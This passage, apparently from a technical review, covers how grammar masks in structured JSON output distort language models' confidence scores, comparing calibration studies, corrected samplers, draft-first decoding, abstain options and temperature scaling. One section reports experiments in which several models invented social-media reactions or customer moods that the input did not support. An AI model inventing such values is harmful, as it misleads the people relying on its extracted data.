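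The mask mainly reduced the number of missing answers. Without it, a reasoning version of Qwen3 gave no probability to any letter in 6,242 of 25,316 cases. That number fell to 58 with the mask and a higher limit on reasoning length. The base version of Gemma 3 27B never had a letter among its 20 most likely tokens, yet it produced a letter every time with the mask. Müller and colleagues left this model out of the calibration results because it hadn't understood the task. A developer who saw only its masked replies could easily miss that problem.

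The instruction-tuned models remained poorly calibrated after rescaling. Many of them put nearly all their probability on one letter whether or not it was right, and the problem was worse on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Mistral's models were an exception. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also almost always put nearly all their probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread theirs more widely and were often at least as well calibrated as base models. Müller and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training, since DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 consider several options in their reasoning, but their data can't establish the cause.

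In a second experiment, twelve models wrote 685,000 longer answers with reasoning. Of the four measures tested, only agreement among ten answers was well calibrated. P(True) and stated confidence had little relation to accuracy. Agreement between samples is much more informative when a model reasons first, because each sample can take a different route to the answer. Cook and Song's findings on repeated sampling seem to contradict this, but their models sampled a bare label at a low temperature.

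### Calibration from free text

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) compared 41 models on nine datasets in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, but measured calibration only on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant commands. They let the models write freely, so a reply's log-probability might describe text that isn't a label. They chose MASSIVE because most of its 60 labels are one or two words long and models usually reproduce them exactly. On the other datasets, replies strayed from the permitted labels more often, which made the log-probabilities harder to interpret as confidence in a label.

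Even on MASSIVE, some of the raw probabilities were clearly too low. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B got 68.8% of 500 commands right and had an ECE of 0.396. That is higher than its error rate of 0.312, which would be impossible if its confidence were too high in every bin. The model may have spread its probability over other ways of writing the answer. A mask would remove those alternatives and raise the confidence, so developers can't use an ECE from free text to judge how well calibrated the same model will be under a schema.

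This may also explain why instruction tuning looked less harmful here than in the multiple-choice benchmark. Ganesh and colleagues found that tuning worsened ECE in five of eight model pairs and improved it in three, including Qwen2.5 7B, where it fell from 0.173 to 0.066. Tuning trains a model to follow the requested format, which raises the raw probability of a valid label. That can correct underconfidence in raw scores, but the gain disappears after rescaling.

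Ganesh and colleagues warn that a very inaccurate model can have a low ECE if its confidence is also low. The lowest ECE in their table, 0.032, belongs to Pythia 1.4B, which got 3% of the commands right. One small reasoning model used up its 20-token limit before answering and got none right, but its ECE of 0.119 was lower than that of many useful models.

### Longer fields and corrected samplers

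No published study appears to have measured ECE for longer JSON fields with and without a grammar mask. The closest evidence is from *Beyond Logprobs*, which tested confidence scores for fields that GPT-4o extracted from invoices. GPT-4o got 73% of the 267 test fields right.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of the value's tokens | 0.245 | 0.705 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.163 | 0.692 |
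| Agreement among five samples | 0.075 | 0.744 |

If the log-probability score was too high throughout, it averaged about 98%, so it was nearly as overconfident as Gemma's label scores. Agreement did much better than in Cook and Song's study, perhaps because a hard-to-read invoice leads to different values in different samples. The comparison doesn't isolate how much of the overconfidence a mask would cause.

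Studies of corrected samplers such as ASAp, CARS and SHIM don't appear to report ECE either. Loula and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's estimated probability and its score, but this is closer to measuring discrimination than calibration, because halving every confidence leaves the correlation unchanged and can change ECE a lot. CARS would suit a direct test because its samples follow the grammar-conditional distribution exactly. Researchers could sample many replies to each prompt with CARS and with local masking, use the share of replies that contain a given field value as the confidence in that value, and compare the two methods' ECE on fields with known answers.

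## Why matching the model's distribution does not ensure calibration

CARS might not do better in that comparison. It samples exactly from the model's own distribution over valid outputs, but calibration depends on which answers are right. The correction therefore improves calibration only if the model's probabilities over valid outputs match how often those outputs are correct better than the masked probabilities do.

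Suppose 1,000 emails all produce the probabilities in the `technical_hardware` example, so local masking reports 60% for that label and an exact correction reports 7%. If 550 of the emails belong under `technical_hardware`, the masked score is off by 5 points and the corrected score is off by 48. If only 100 do, the masked score is off by 50 points and the corrected score is off by 3. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which score is better calibrated.

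On real data too, following the model's distribution can give worse calibration. In Cook and Song's tests, total likelihood, which follows the model's distribution over labels, had a higher mean ECE than length normalisation, which departs from it.

Even a model that predicts text perfectly could give the company the wrong probability. Suppose its probabilities match how people at many companies would label this email, with 57% writing `technical_support`, 40% `billing` and 3% `technical_hardware`. The corrected 7% is then the share of `technical_hardware` among people who wrote one of the two permitted labels. But the company's staff can use only those two labels, so those who would have written `technical_support` elsewhere must also choose one, and conditioning on valid output leaves them out. Listing and defining the labels in the prompt works better, because the model's probabilities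 can then reflect the company's labeling scheme.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The right confidence depends on what `technical_support` means for this company. If it is the model's usual name for what the company calls `technical_hardware`, its probability should count towards that label, which gives 0.57 + 0.03 = 0.60, the same as the masked score. If it names a different category, such as software problems, it supports neither label and the corrected 7% is right. In between, let w be the share of its probability that counts towards `technical_hardware`, and discard the rest:

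P(`technical_hardware`) = (0.03 + 0.57w) / (0.43 + 0.57w)

| w | Probability of `technical_hardware` |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 1 | 60% |

The company could estimate w from past emails by letting the model name a category freely and checking which label the staff gave whenever the model wrote `technical_support`.

The masked score equals the grouped one at w = 1 only because the two names share a first token. If the model had put the 0.57 on `hardware_issue`, the mask would have blocked that name at its first token, so local masking would also have given 7%. Local masking groups strings by how they begin, so if a schema allowed `very negative` but not `very positive`, local masking would move the probability of the best rating to the worst one.

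*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how strings with the same meaning compete for probability. When the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", loses probability to "Bathtub", which is not listed. GPT-3 also ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

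Their remedy divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". This favours options that the question makes much more likely, even if their wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another science test, ARC-Easy. The ratio can exceed 1, so it can't be used directly as a confidence, though it can help to choose an answer.

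*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple test for whether competition could have changed the chosen answer. It could not have if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath", 0.35 on "puddle" and 0.10 elsewhere, giving all of the 0.10 to "puddle" would raise it only to 0.45. In the email example, the 0.57 outside the options exceeds the gap of 0.37 between `billing` and `technical_hardware`, so competition could have changed the answer.

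We can extend the test to confidence. Let a be a label's raw probability and m the probability outside all labels. The label's grouped probability can range from a, if all of m belongs to other labels, to a + m, if all of it belongs to this label. This puts `technical_hardware` between 3% and 60%. In the yes-or-no example, both models give 67% after masking, but the range is 6% to 97% for model A and 66% to 67% for model B.

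### When the model's own probabilities are calibrated

Fidelity to the model's distribution is useful if that distribution is calibrated over meanings, as it is for some models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. They ran over 650 experiments on trivia and maths with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters.

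Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a meaning but right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every string with that meaning would reduce the loss, so training should already have made this change if it was easy to learn. They prove that a model is calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. The claim that training finds all the easy adjustments is partly conjecture. The explanation also requires the model to predict roughly how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, which it often can't do when it has to reason first. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right even when many samples gave different answers.

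Training after the base stage can break this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral 7B model and a version trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Imitation training uses the same next-token loss as base training, while preference training uses a different one.

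Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models collapse, giving one answer letter nearly all the probability. They distinguish this from ordinary overconfidence, in which scores are too high but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a tuned model gives one label 99.9% on every email, a correction that exactly matches the model's distribution will also give that label 99.9% every time.

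### When valid outputs are rare

Even a well-calibrated base model may be unreliable when valid outputs are a tiny part of its distribution. Let V be the true frequency of valid outputs in the training text. An error in how the model splits probability among those outputs adds only

V · KL(true split ‖ model's split)

to the average training loss. Suppose the true split between two labels is 30% to 70% and the model has it the wrong way round. The divergence is 0.34 nats. If valid outputs make up half of the text, the error adds 0.17 nats to the loss, which training would easily detect. If they are one in a million, it adds 0.00000034 nats, and training has almost no reason to fix it.

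The model may still divide probability correctly among the valid outputs by generalising from similar text, but Holtzman et al. and Wiegreffe et al. both warn that probabilities in the unlikely tail are poorly calibrated. Dividing by the valid outputs' tiny total probability turns these into ordinary-looking percentages. If two labels have raw probabilities of 0.0000007 and 0.0000003, the first gets a corrected confidence of 70%, and a small change to the prompt could plausibly reverse their order.

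Low valid mass is less worrying if it comes from a step all valid outputs share, such as the opening brace, because the label probabilities are then not in the tail of the distribution. Moderately low mass can also be harmless, as it was for the base models that Müller and colleagues tested.

### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues avoid the problem of rare valid outputs by using a draft to raise the retained mass. In their method, Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding, a model first drafts an answer without a mask. The same model or a smaller one then receives the question and the draft and writes the JSON under a mask.

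The table compares this with ordinary masking by the XGrammar engine. A reply counts only if it is both valid and correct.

| Correct and valid (%) | GSM8K, masked | GSM8K, draft first | MATH500, masked | MATH500, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.2 | 84.5 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
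| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Some of the gain comes from writing more text. When both methods had the same total number of tokens on MATH500, the draft raised the 1.5B model's score only from 14.0% to 17.4%, and the 8B model's from 28.6% to 32.2%.

Reddy and colleagues say rescaling causes most of the accuracy loss from masking. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28. But without the mask they scored only the answer, so a model could ignore the schema and reason in plain text. The mask removed that freedom and also rescaled the probabilities, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

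They also report that the mean probability of Llama 3.2 3B's replies on GSM8K rose from 0.393 with ordinary masking to 0.527 with a draft. They say this higher confidence directly contributed to accuracy. It is unclear what the 0.527 measures, because they give the same figure for the second stage alone and for the product of that stage's probability and the draft's, and the product should be smaller.

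A higher probability in the second stage is not evidence of better calibration, because the draft has already settled the answer. If the draft ends with "so this is a billing question", the model will write `billing` with a probability close to 1 whether or not the draft is right. The probability that takes all possible drafts d into account is

P(y | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

Suppose 60% of drafts classify an email as billing and 40% as hardware, and the second stage copies the draft's classification with probability 0.99. The company sees 99% confidence every time, although the method as a whole chooses `billing` only about 60% of the time.

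Reddy and colleagues' results show how closely the second stage follows the draft. In four models, between 73% and 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, but only 0.2% to 3.3% of wrong drafts did. The company could get a more useful confidence estimate by generating several drafts, filling in the schema from each, and using the share of replies that agree. Müller and colleagues found this kind of agreement well calibrated for models that reason first, but it multiplies the computation needed.

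### An "unknown" option

Adding a value such as `unclear` to the schema lets the output show uncertainty that the mask would otherwise hide. In the yes-or-no example, it raises model A's retained mass from 0.09 to 0.99 and lowers the reported probability of "yes" from 67% to 6%. The wording matters, because if the schema calls the option `insufficient_evidence` and the model would otherwise write "unclear", the mask still removes most of the probability. The option also doesn't fix the `technical_hardware` problem, because once the model has written `technical`, the mask still forces `_hardware`.

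Models vary greatly in whether they use such an option. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post. The input gave the number of likes and replies but no reply text, so any specific reaction was invented. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction when asked for free text, for JSON with an "insufficient evidence" or null option, and for JSON without such an option.

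| Invented answers (%) | Free text | JSON with option | JSON without option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 needed the option to avoid inventing answers. Opus mostly avoided inventing them even without it, but by refusing to fill in the schema. These schemas were only in the prompt. When a grammar enforced them, five open models never used the option in the three fields that described the reaction, in 203 trials. They used it 12 times in a fourth field, for how controversial the post was.

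Usman concludes that the models chose not to use an option available to them. However, the test counted only the values they wrote. The option may have been more probable on these posts than on posts with visible replies, yet never the most likely value. A company that records log-probabilities could check this.

A second test used support tickets with no transcript of the phone call. When the schema required a value from a fixed list (an enum) for the customer's mood, GPT-5.5 invented one in all 20 cases. It never invented a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. The option is therefore most important for enums, where no other valid output can indicate doubt.

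Some models do use an option to abstain when they are unsure. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. The models abstained mainly on questions where their first answer had a low probability. Gemma 3 27B abstained less when the researchers changed its internal activations to raise its confidence, and more when they lowered its confidence. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

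A model may abstain at a confidence level that doesn't suit the company. If a right label earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Kumaran and colleagues found that models can follow an explicit threshold in the prompt. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that when only the penalty for errors rose, models kept stating the same confidence and abstained less often than that confidence implied they should. It is safer for the company's software to apply the threshold.

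### Retained mass as a warning

For single-token labels, reporting the retained mass beside the label gives a range of possible grouped probabilities that is 1 minus the retained mass wide. For longer labels, the company needs the total raw probability of all the labels, because the retained mass at one token may not reveal the problem, as happens with `technical_hardware`.

A high retained mass doesn't mean the answer is right. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the answer options for MMLU questions without the questions. The options' combined probability rose from almost nothing to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed close to chance. Across prompts, as the options' combined probability increased, accuracy tended to rise for FLAN-T5 but tended to fall for OPT 30B.

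Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the logarithm of the retained mass, summed over a reply, and whether the reply was correct. They state that retained mass does not directly measure correct reasoning, and their selection test supports this. With five drafts per MATH500 problem, choosing the reply with the highest retained mass gave 47.0% correct for the 3B model and 35.2% for the 8B model, barely above their main results of 46.8% and 35.0%. A majority vote gave 50.0% and 39.4%. The correlation may come mostly from differences between easy and hard problems. If so, retained mass could still help the company decide which emails to review, but the company would need to set the cut-off using labelled emails processed with the same model, prompt and schema.

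### Asking for confidence separately

The company can also send the email and the chosen label back to the model and request a free-text estimate of how likely the label is to be right. The mask doesn't affect this reply, and the estimate can be based on the label's meaning instead of the probability of its wording. For example, the reply can flag `technical_hardware` as a poor fit for a software problem.

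Kumaran and colleagues used a separate query of this kind, with ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The stated level helped predict whether a model would abstain even after they accounted for the model's token probabilities, so it adds some information. But it was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, which agrees with Cook and Song's results for labels.

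Müller and colleagues found that, on longer answers, instruction-tuned models nearly always gave one of a few high confidence scores, and these scores were unrelated to accuracy. The gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on hard science questions. A stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for the label's probability, but it might be useful as a second input to a score fitted on labelled emails.

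### Temperature scaling on labelled data

Temperature scaling uses labelled data to fit a single number τ, and divides the label scores s(y) by it before the softmax:

p̂(y) = exp(s(y) / τ) / Σ exp(s(y′) / τ), summed over all labels y′

This works like a sampling temperature, except that it changes only the reported confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the value that gave the lowest ECE on 1,000 questions and then applied it to 1,000 others.

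Temperature scaling can't change which label is most probable, so it can't correct the error when a mask has moved probability to the wrong label. In the email example, τ = 2 lowers the corrected confidence in `billing` from 93% to 79%, but no value of τ makes `technical_hardware` the top label.

Temperature scaling also does little to improve discrimination. Kumaran and colleagues state that it leaves AUROC unchanged, which is strictly true only for two labels. For example, if one email has label probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and another has 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, setting τ = 2 lowers the top probability to just over 50% for the first and 48% for the second, which reverses their ranking by confidence. But if a model gives almost the same score to every email, as Müller and colleagues found for some tuned models, no value of τ can recover the missing information. The company should check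 AUROC before fitting anything.

The fitted τ applies only to the setup that produced the scores. A new model, prompt or schema requires a new τ, and so does a server update that switches from raw to masked log-probabilities. A single τ also can't correct a model that is overconfident about hardware and underconfident about billing.

With enough labelled emails, the company can test whether the masked or the corrected score is better. It can fit a separate τ for each score on half of the emails, then compare their accuracy, ECE and AUROC on the other half.
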